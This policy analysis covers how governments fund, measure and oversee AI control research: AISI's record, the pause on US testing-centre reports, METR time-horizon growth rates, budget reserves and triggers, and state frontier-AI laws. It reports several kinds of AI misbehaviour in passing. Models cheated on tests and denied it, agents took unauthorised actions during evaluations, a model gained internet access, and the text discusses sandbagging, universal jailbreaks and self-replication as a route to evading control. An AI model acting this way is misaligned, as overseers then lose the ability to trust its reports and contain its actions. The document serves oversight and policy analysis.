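Most of these measures are easy to inflate. A team can split one study into three papers, and a company can download a free tool without running it. Credit for a new law is especially hard to assign, because legislators draw on many sources. The auditor can at least check whether the official justification for the law cites the research.

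The number of flaws fixed is the closest measure of reduced harm, provided somebody tests the repairs. Suppose a public laboratory finds 40 flaws in a model and the company fixes 30 of them before release. The laboratory then tries slightly altered versions of the attacks that exploited those 30 flaws, and 12 still work. A press release could truthfully mention 40 flaws found or 30 fixed, but only 18 of the repairs held.

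### AISI's record

In *Our 2025 year in review*, AISI's director lists ten achievements (Beaumont, 2025). Many are activities, such as testing more models, signing partnerships and running exercises for officials. Others are results that an auditor can trace to public money.

The strongest example comes from tests of safeguards against using AI to make biological weapons. Working with OpenAI and Anthropic, AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of forbidden request. Beaumont writes that the institute helped fix critical flaws but does not say how many.

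AISI and the company Grey Swan reported 62,000 vulnerabilities in their red-teaming study of AI agents. An auditor should ask how many of these are distinct, since thousands of successful attacks may exploit the same weakness.

AISI's software is another traceable result. Beaumont reports that governments, companies and academics use its tools, including Inspect and ControlArena, though a list of the companies that run them regularly would be better evidence. AISI also published its first paper in *Science*, a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants. That paper would rank highly in an assessment based on publications, but it has little to do with control. AISI's less prominent work on detecting *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, is much more relevant.

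In July 2026, AISI published a result that a company might have preferred to keep quiet. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AISI tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. The result helps researchers understand the problem but does not solve it.

*UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that agents had taken unauthorised actions during AISI's own tests. The incident affected 10 of 122 test runs, and AISI partly blamed its evaluation design, according to *英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控* (吕, 2026). An institute that studies control should have contained its own agents better, but its decision to publish the failure is a good sign for its independence.

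No independent body appears to have examined whether AISI gives value for money. The latest work in the National Audit Office's *Science and innovation* listing includes an audit of the parent department's 2025/26 accounts, but that kind of audit checks whether the department recorded its spending properly, not whether the research was good.

A full review could look for the kinds of problems the watchdog found in 2024 with the UK Space Agency. The same department had not made clear what the agency should deliver and by when, and the agency's arrangements for evaluating its work were insufficient. An auditor could ask AISI for its written goals from two years ago and compare them with what it has done since.

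### Why no measure shows that models are more controllable

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* comes closest to measuring outcomes. It compares two models released six months apart and finds that, for some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to defeat one model's safeguards as the other's. But the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

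The 40-fold difference can't show what public funding achieved. The companies may have strengthened the safeguards without AISI's help, and the two models differed in other ways. The figure also measures resistance to human misuse, not control.

Safeguard statistics also depend on how hard the attackers try. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that attacks using hidden instructions were succeeding less often over time, but that skilled attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a single attempt would succeed only about 7 per cent of the time. A company could therefore quote 7 per cent and an opponent 50 per cent for the same safeguard.

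AI models' success rate on AISI's tests of self-replication, an ability that could help them evade control, rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. Total risk could therefore rise even as monitors improve. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he thinks the companies' mixture of training and monitoring could work. But he said their evidence comes from models that are not yet superhuman, and safeguards may fail when models pass that point.

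A controlled experiment could reduce this uncertainty. Researchers would take one frontier model and instruct or train it to sabotage some of its tasks. They would then randomly assign tasks to either the company's existing safeguards or those safeguards plus a publicly funded method. A separate red team would adapt its attacks to each arrangement. Both arrangements would have to block the same small share of honest actions, because otherwise a monitor that blocked everything would score best.

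Suppose the existing safeguards miss 20 per cent of sabotage attempts and the new method reduces this to 10 per cent. The study would need about 200 attempts with the new method and 200 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5 per cent risk of finding a difference where none exists. If each attempt took five hours at $4 an hour, the model fees for all 400 would be $8,000. The red team would cost far more, and the company would have to allow the test.

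This experiment would show that the method works on that model, but not that the grant was needed, because somebody else might have developed the method anyway. If a funder draws lots among proposals near its cutoff, it can follow both the winners and the losers. Suppose companies later adopt methods from six of 20 winning projects and two of 20 losing ones. With eight adoptions in total, chance alone would give the winners a lead at least that large about 12 per cent of the time. The funder would need to combine several rounds before drawing a conclusion, so it should keep in touch with unsuccessful applicants from the start.

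### The American centre's troubles in 2026

Good measures are of little use if a government can stop the results from being published. In the spring of 2026, the Commerce Department's testing centre hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, as its director. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reported that Burns was out after four days. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July after about three months. *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) called this a delicate moment for federal technology policy. Nobody gave a reason for the resignation, according to *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director, ABC News reported.

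The centre's public reports stopped between those two departures. In an order signed on 2 June, President Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. The pause was still in force five months later.

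Control of the centre was also moving towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported in October that six months earlier the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. Three of the centre's senior staff were due to move to the White House and report to them. The informal reporting that former officials described in November shifted control further towards the White House.

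#### Interference or influence?

Critics see political interference on the industry's behalf. An informal reporting line might leave no record of who asked for a finding to be changed. The silence matters more because much of American oversight is voluntary. In September Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing", and the administration has not explained how it will check that they comply.

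A White House official gave The Information a more practical explanation, saying that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the government makes decisions on AI. There is also a reasonable case for secrecy, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help criminals do the same.

A letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) complicates both accounts. Budd, a Republican, supported the NSA's role but asked Cairncross and Kratsios in June to let the centre publish where possible. He pointed out that the centre's reports had exposed security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Those reports helped American companies, so protecting the industry does not easily explain why the White House stopped everything. A struggle between agencies over who tests AI models fits the evidence at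 least as well.

There is no public evidence that anyone altered a finding. The centre may well have gained influence, but it has lost some of its independence, and there is little sign of the extra money that supporters of the move hoped for. The president requested an increase before the reports stopped, and Congress has not approved it. If publication resumed and included at least one report that embarrassed an American company, that would be good evidence against the critics.

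Britain has some of the same weaknesses. In February 2025 a minister changed AISI's remit without needing a new law. The written statement making the change, preserved by Parallel Parliament (2025), also created a team to study criminal misuse. Later that year the head of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, announced her departure after political pressure to focus on defence, according to Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025). AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also served as the prime minister's AI adviser for about a year. That brought AISI at least as close to the head of government as the American centre is now, but AISI continued to publish.

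### Keeping staff and getting access to models

Two of AISI's most senior technical leaders left full-time work there in 2026. Irving went to Resolution. Leung gave up both full-time government jobs at the end of September because of personal circumstances and became AISI's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

Neither of them went to an AI company. Irving still works on alignment, so his move may benefit the field. But a public institute suffers when experienced people leave. If 20 of its 100 technical staff leave each year, and each replacement takes six months to hire and another six to become useful, the institute loses up to a fifth of its technical capacity. An auditor should ask for the number of departures each year by seniority and destination, because staff who expect to work for a company next may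 hesitate to criticise it.

AISI's dependence on companies became obvious in September 2026. Anthropic did not give it early access to Mythos 5.1, the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described withholding access as the company's decision.

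Two weeks later, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their next models from AISI until American officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites sources who said the request came from Cairncross's office. A senior American official defended the request by saying "they're American companies". In October, the British AI minister said AISI would keep its early access, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026).

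A minister's assurance cannot bind a foreign company or the American government. An auditor should therefore record, for each major model, how many days before release AISI received it, what the company let AISI's staff examine, and whether the company could block publication. If AISI tested eight of ten major models one year and four of ten the next, the same budget would have paid for testing half as many models.

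### The charge of a self-interested circle

Some sceptics distrust the entire field. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by the Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against online censorship, describes a self-reinforcing cycle. In this account, AI companies commission evaluations, safety organisations publicise alarming incidents, donors pay for journalists to cover them, and the resulting fear creates demand for more evaluators. The group's examples include METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half its money from the US government.

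The same people and organisations often have several roles in this field. AISI has a research partnership with Google DeepMind and agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and companies helped to pay for its alignment grants. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give the Commerce Department's centre more money. Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining AISI, and at OpenAI he hired Beth Barnes, who later founded METR.

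Defenders can reply that AISI publishes findings that embarrass its partners. This answers the suspicion that companies have bought its silence, but it does not fully answer the Foundation for Freedom Online, because bad news about AI also helps an evaluator argue for a larger budget. Reassuring results, such as AISI's report that some safeguards had become much harder to defeat, are better evidence that it is not trying to spread alarm. The disputes of 2026 also make a coordinated circle less plausible, since the White House removed a former Anthropic employee within days and Anthropic withheld a model from AISI.

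Shared interests are a reason to check a finding, but they do not make it false. Few people can test a frontier model, and most of them learned how at an AI company or a safety organisation, so a rule excluding everyone with such ties would leave hardly anyone to do the work. Evaluators can reduce the need for trust by releasing their test code and enough data for a critic to repeat the analysis.

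### Safeguards for an independent institute

The first safeguard should be a duty to publish, because other safeguards depend on people knowing what the institute found. The law could require the institute to release each evaluation within 90 days, with dangerous details in a classified annex. If it withheld a report, it would have to publish the title, the reason and the name of the official who decided to withhold it. If the institute completed 12 evaluations and released eight, Parliament or Congress could then ask about the other four.

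A fixed term would make it harder to remove an AI institute's director over an unwelcome finding. The head of Britain's National Audit Office is a strong model. The House of Commons must approve the appointment and, according to the National Audit Office (2024), the law lets the head report directly to Parliament. A five-year term for the institute's director, with dismissal only for stated reasons, would copy part of this arrangement. In the United States, the president's constitutional power over executive officials could limit how much Congress can protect the director.

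AISI sits inside a government department, under a director general who is also responsible for promoting the opportunities of AI. Establishing the institute in statute, as in the pending American bill, would make it harder for a minister to close it or change its purpose. But a detailed law could quickly go out of date, so lawmakers should specify the institute's purpose, appointments and publication duties, and let it choose its research. A less drastic model is the Government Office for Science, which the same department administers but which is functionally independent.

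Outside review would test the quality of the work. The National Audit Office could examine value for money, but it does not question the government's policy objectives, so a separate panel could decide every three years whether control research deserves funding. The panel should include people with no grants from the institute and no shares in AI companies, and at least one member from a field such as aviation safety.

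A panel of five reviewers working 20 days each at £1,000 a day would cost £100,000. Paying an outside team another £300,000 to repeat three of the institute's evaluations would bring the total to £400,000, or about 0.2 per cent of AISI's planned spending over three years. The panel should choose which evaluations to repeat and send its report to the legislature and the minister on the same day.

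## Matching the pace of funding and law to the pace of AI

A budget or a law takes months or years to pass, and AI systems keep improving in the meantime. Legal scholars call this the *pacing problem*, a term Gary Marchant and two co-editors used in the title of a 2011 book on emerging technologies. A government can estimate how far AI will advance during the delay, then decide whether to shorten the delay, plan around it or try to slow AI down.

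### A formula for the gap

The best-known measure of AI progress is the *time horizon*, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long tasks take human experts. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time at software tasks that take an expert two hours. The model usually works several times faster than the expert.

If the horizon doubles every *d* months and a decision takes *L* months to take effect, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) in that time. An American budget takes about 18 months from an agency's first draft to the start of the fiscal year. With a doubling time of seven months, that is about 2.6 doublings, or about sixfold growth.

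The result depends heavily on the doubling time, *d*. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Using a larger set of tasks, METR put it at 4.3 months (131 days) since 2023. A separate analysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, also found 4.3 months, with a 95 per cent range of 3.7 to 5.1. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest figure, 3.6 months.

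| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Trend from 2019 to 2025 | 6 times |
| 5.1 months | Slow end of the separate analysis | 12 times |
| 4.3 months | Trend since 2023 | 18 times |
| 4 months | Round figure for planning | 23 times |
| 3.6 months | METR's update of November 2026 | 32 times |

Shortening a decision by one doubling time halves the factor by which AI grows while the decision is being made. At a doubling time of four months, a government that cuts its budget cycle from 18 months to 14 reduces that factor from 23 to 11.

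The doubling time is more certain than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated both after allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An untested possibility is that METR hired stronger experts for the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

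Most of the uncertainty in these measurements comes from long tasks, because few people have been paid to complete them. As of January 2026, METR had measured how long people took on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Planners should therefore use a range of doubling times and avoid plans that depend on the newest model's exact time horizon.

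### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the law entered into force 1,198 days later, on 1 August 2024. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives doubling times for AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete, of about 210 days historically and 185 days in 2024. At those rates, the horizon doubled 5.8 times while the EU was making the law, growing about 57-fold. METR's original range for the long-run doubling time, 162 to 223 days, implies growth of between 41-fold and 168-fold.

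The law was less outdated than these figures suggest, because legislators kept changing it. The Commission's draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the member states added them after the release of ChatGPT and settled the main points in December 2023. Between then and August 2024, the horizon grew by a factor of only about 2.4.

However, developers of general-purpose models did not have to follow the new rules until August 2025, and by then the horizon had grown about 13-fold since the political agreement. This is the most useful of the three results, because an auditor should measure the delay from when lawmakers could last easily change the text to when somebody has to obey it.

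### What task length leaves out

A longer horizon does not mean proportionally greater danger. A model that can break into a hospital's network in 20 minutes is a serious problem, while one that can spend a day tidying a database may threaten nobody. A 23-fold longer horizon also does not mean that a control programme needs 23 times as much money.

Equal proportional increases in the length of tasks AI can complete do not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models of 2023 and 2024 were advancing through that easier range, so part of the growth in task length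 during the AI Act's passage reflects a smaller gain in ability than it appears to.

A larger dispute is over how well METR's chart reflects real work. METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of the chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

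If task length overstated real work by the same factor every year, the formula would still give the right growth. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolated, which would mean a longer doubling time. Four months of data from one company is too little to settle this, and Naam's comparison relies on horizons inferred from other benchmarks rather than measured by METR.

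Other tests also suggest that progress is uneven. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Designing evaluations is a large part of control research, so a government cannot yet assume that AI progress will speed up its own programme as much as it speeds up coding.

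A law that is slow to change can also keep working if it specifies a result instead of a technology. For example, a law that makes banks refund unauthorised payments needs no amendment to cover theft by an AI agent. Laws that require a particular test are less durable, because the test may be obsolete by the time the law takes effect.

### Is progress speeding up?

The formula assumes a steady doubling time, but AI may now be accelerating its own development. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and holding about 15 interviews. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About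 Twice as Fast* (2026).

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals.

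METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate Anthropic's competitors. METR took no payment for the work, and according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The evidence deserves some weight because it changed the minds of the people who examined it, even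 though others cannot see it.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own work in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of changes. Google attributed Argon's unusually high scores to more computing power and investment. By late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, was describing AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in recent gains.

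The two companies may simply differ, since they use AI in different ways and measure progress with different indexes. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic develops AI around twice as quickly as a year ago. This finding is of limited use to planners because it concerns one company and mostly tasks with clear answers.

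Even so, the possible effect on public budgets is large. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, task length would grow 512-fold over an 18-month cycle instead of 23-fold. If progress sped up by only 1.4 times, the growth would be about 79-fold. Both estimates assume that growth in task length speeds up as much as growth in the benchmark index, which nobody has shown. They are still a reason to build flexibility into a budget now, because a firm estimate could take longer than the doubling time to produce.

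Control researchers can use the same tools as the companies if they get them promptly. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, but it suggests that a government laboratory would work significantly more slowly if it used the previous model.

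### AI events beside public decisions

The dates show how quickly a plan can lose touch with the technology:

| Period | AI development | Public decision |
|---|---|---|
| June–August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes | Britain sets AISI's budget to March 2030 |
| January–February 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours | The US enacts its 2026 appropriation |
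| April 2026 | Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview | The president sends Congress the 2027 request |
| June 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 for general use | A House committee approves a bill on the American testing centre |
| September–October 2026 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Britain promises AISI more money |
| November 2026 | METR reports faster progress at Anthropic | The Senate Appropriations Committee releases its 2027 bill |

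The American budget request for 2027 is the clearest example of a plan that events made outdated, because officials prepared it before the release of Mythos Preview. IFP describes the government's response to the model as improvised. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency that protects the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to the model.

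The date of the request is only part of the explanation, because Congress could have responded by appropriating more than the president requested. By 5 December, eight months after the request, it had still not passed a 2027 appropriation. With a doubling time of four months, task length would quadruple over that period.

Britain appears to have moved much faster, but officials had probably discussed an increase in AISI's funding before the incident at OpenAI, since finance ministries negotiate a budget over several months. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. HM Treasury promised AISI the extra money on 24 October, just over a month after the pause began. That promise is an early step, so a fairer measure runs from the Spending Review of June 2025 to the first new researcher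 the money pays for, a wait of at least 16 months.

Specialists have trouble keeping their forecasts current as well. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, predicted that the best model would have a time horizon of about 24 hours at the end of the year. Less than two months later, after Opus 4.6 came out, Cotra judged that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). An agency that must forecast 18 months ahead will probably do worse, and its budget request should state which assumptions the amount depends on.

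### Why counts of bills mislead

People often judge how well governments are keeping up with AI by counting laws. Stanford University's AI Index counted 88 AI bills proposed in the US Congress in 2022 and 181 in 2023, almost none of which passed. States passed more. The AI Index's 2025 edition counted 49 state AI laws in 2023 and 131 in 2024. By mid-2025, every state had introduced AI bills that year, and 38 had adopted or enacted about 100 measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures.

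The last two counts come from organisations that use different definitions, and the second covers only part of a year, so the difference between them is not evidence that lawmaking slowed down in 2025. The National Conference's total also includes resolutions, which may only express an opinion.

A count also gives every measure the same weight. On one day in June 2026, the House Science Committee approved the bill on the American testing centre and about nine others. Roll Call lists bills on AI lessons in schools, the energy and water that data centres use, the origin of digital content and a voluntary scheme for tracking flaws in AI. The bills on the centre and on tracking flaws come closest to control research, but neither provides any money.

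The number of bills proposed is an even weaker measure, because legislators may introduce the same bill in both chambers and again after every election. The share of bills that pass is no better, since a legislature can raise it by proposing fewer. To judge whether a government is keeping pace, an auditor should choose a few important events, such as the release of Mythos Preview, and count the days until a binding rule took effect or a new research team started work.

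### Reserves and multi-year budgets

A reserve is money that a legislature approves in advance for needs it cannot yet describe. Suppose officials can release it in six weeks and a new team takes six months to hire. If task length doubles every four months, it grows about 3.6-fold before the team starts. If the money instead takes 18 months to arrive through an ordinary budget, and hiring takes just as long, task length grows 64-fold. Hiring accounts for most of the delay that remains with a reserve, so a reserve works better if the agency already has contracts with outside teams that could start within weeks.

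IFP suggests that the US Commerce Department could use its fund for one-off expenses to meet sudden needs and to keep the testing centre running until Congress appropriates enough money.

Finance ministries dislike reserves because idle money is an easy target for cuts and officials may spend it on weak projects just before it expires. The Stand Up for Science Foundation reports growing concern in Congress that federal agencies are delaying, redirecting or failing to spend the research money it gave them. A reserve would give those agencies more discretion. Congress could limit the problem by requiring agencies to explain publicly whenever they use the reserve, and also if they leave it untouched for a year.

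Multi-year funding lets an institute offer long contracts and protects it from gaps between annual budgets, but it fixes the amount too early. The British plan of June 2025 runs for almost five years. In that time, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow 280-fold even at the slower doubling time of seven months. The pending bill on the American centre has the same problem, since it would authorise an identical sum every year until 2032. It would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed removing the cap but withdrew the amendment because nobody knew the right number.

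A government can combine the two methods by guaranteeing a minimum for several years and reviewing the rest annually. If an institute receives £60 million a year, the government might guarantee £45 million for staff and long projects, allocate £6 million through the annual review and hold £9 million in reserve.

### Spending triggers

A spending trigger releases money automatically when a test result passes a threshold, so the government debates the funding in advance. Suppose it agrees to release the £9 million when the best model reaches a horizon of ten hours. Cotra reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent range of 5.3 to 66. The institute would say the model had passed the threshold, but the finance ministry could reply that the evidence did not prove it, because the range extends below ten hours.

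Anthropic's experience shows how hard thresholds are to apply. Its safety policy includes one for dramatic acceleration of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the acceleration threshold, because of what it expected from future models. That was nearly four months after 15 July, or about one doubling time.

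Thresholds also give people a reason to influence the test. An institute that receives the money would like a high score, and a company that fears regulation would like a low one. The model could also distort the result by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.

A better trigger would measure whether control methods still work. Suppose an outside red team runs 200 sabotage attempts with each new frontier model against the best available monitor, and the government releases the reserve if the monitor misses more than 15 per cent. If the monitor misses 50 attempts, the failure rate is 25 per cent, give or take six points, which is clearly above the threshold. Officials can also use the result to decide what to spend the money on. The rule should specify what happens when a company refuses access to its model, because a refusal would otherwise block the funding.

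### Laws that delegate detail

Legislators can write the purpose of a law and let a regulator set the numbers. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, and lets the European Commission change that figure without a new law. The European Parliament and the member states normally have three months to object. At a doubling time of four months, task length would grow about 1.7 times in that time, compared with 57 times during the passage of the Act.

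The drafting and consultation before the three months can take much longer, so delegation saves time only if the regulator has enough specialists. Delegation also moves important choices to officials whom voters cannot remove, and companies may find a small regulator easier to influence than a parliament. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so Congress would have to say explicitly which details the agency may change. An expiry date for each delegated rule would help in both systems, because the regulator would have to justify keeping the rule.

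### Slowing development

The remaining option is to lengthen the doubling time. Increasing it from four months to eight would reduce growth over an 18-month budget cycle from 23-fold to fivefold without changing the budget process.

People inside the industry now propose this too. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

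In November, Amodei set out a legislative plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

As a rough calculation, suppose a company produces a much stronger model every 180 days, and all progress stops during a wait of 60 to 90 days. The interval between models would grow to between 240 and 270 days, and a doubling time of four months would become 5.3 to 6 months. Growth over 18 months would then be eightfold to tenfold instead of 23-fold. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working during the wait.

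David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. The charge is reasonable, since Anthropic can afford mandatory assessments better than a new rival can. But it fits the assessments better than it fits a wait that applies only to the most capable models, which would mainly delay the leading companies.

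Competition between countries is a harder problem. The best openly available Chinese models are some months behind the leading American ones, and repeated waits of two or three months could erase that lead unless China accepted similar limits. Nobody has yet shown how one government could verify that another's laboratories were waiting. This is a good argument for the research the open letter requests, since governments can develop verification methods before deciding whether to slow AI development.

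Slowing AI would also postpone its benefits, including new medicines. Supporters can answer that a short delay would do little harm compared with a serious loss of control, but the strength of that answer depends on how large the risk is, which no one can measure well.

A wait of 60 days would give a well-staffed institute time for several rounds of tests and repairs, since METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a single model's time horizon. An institute that had to start hiring when the wait began would not finish in time to use it.

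## Choosing rules for the companies that build the models

Most AI agents run on a few frontier models, so rules for a handful of developers cover most agents in use. A government can make these companies publish safety plans, report incidents, hire auditors or submit models for testing before release. The choice of rules affects a research budget because such rules can give control researchers evidence that only the companies hold, and some rules cannot work until somebody has developed a reliable test.

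| Rule | Who it covers | Main duty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers whose models took more than 10^26 calculations to train; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | State Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California, but report within 72 hours; register with the state | State Attorney General and a new oversight office |
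| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | As in California | Report within 72 hours; from 2028, publish a framework and hire an auditor every year | State Attorney General and emergency management agency |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 calculations | Assess and reduce severe risks; report serious incidents | European Commission |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Closed American models with leading hacking ability | Give the government up to 30 days to test before release | Nobody, formally |
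| US voluntary pact of September 2026 | Leading AI companies | Police themselves | Nobody, formally |
| US consumer protection inquiry | Anthropic, OpenAI and reportedly others | Provide documents and testimony | Federal Trade Commission |

### Safety frameworks and incident reports

Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a *frontier AI framework* that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The unofficial copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps to create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

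The framework has to cover models that the company uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Managing that risk is control in the narrow sense, so a research funder can use the frameworks to see which methods the companies already rely on.

However, each company writes its own framework, and the state can fine the company for breaking it. A developer that promises to monitor every action of its internal agents but monitors only 98 per cent has broken the law, while one that promises "appropriate monitoring" and checks 40 per cent probably hasn't. A legislature could reduce this incentive to write vague promises by requiring every developer to publish the share of agent actions it monitors and its monitor's error rate.

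The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made companies' risk assessments of internal models confidential.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act's definitions closely follow California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds a requirement that large developers register and renew every two years. It also makes them pay the costs of the office that administers the law, so an auditor should not count that office as taxpayer-funded. The fees cover administration,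 so they are unlikely to fund research grants.

Both states require every frontier developer to report incidents, but the fines apply only to large ones. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that trained a frontier model would have to report an incident but would face no fine under these provisions if it didn't.

Researchers will see little of what the companies report, because both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California will publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027, and New York will do so from January 2028. Because there are so few developers, hiding a company's identity may require removing the technical details that would help someone design a better monitor.

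In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Keshav Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform financial regulators already use. New York may also share reports with other government bodies, and California may share them with the federal government, so a public research institute could receive them. A university team with a government grant would still need separate permission.

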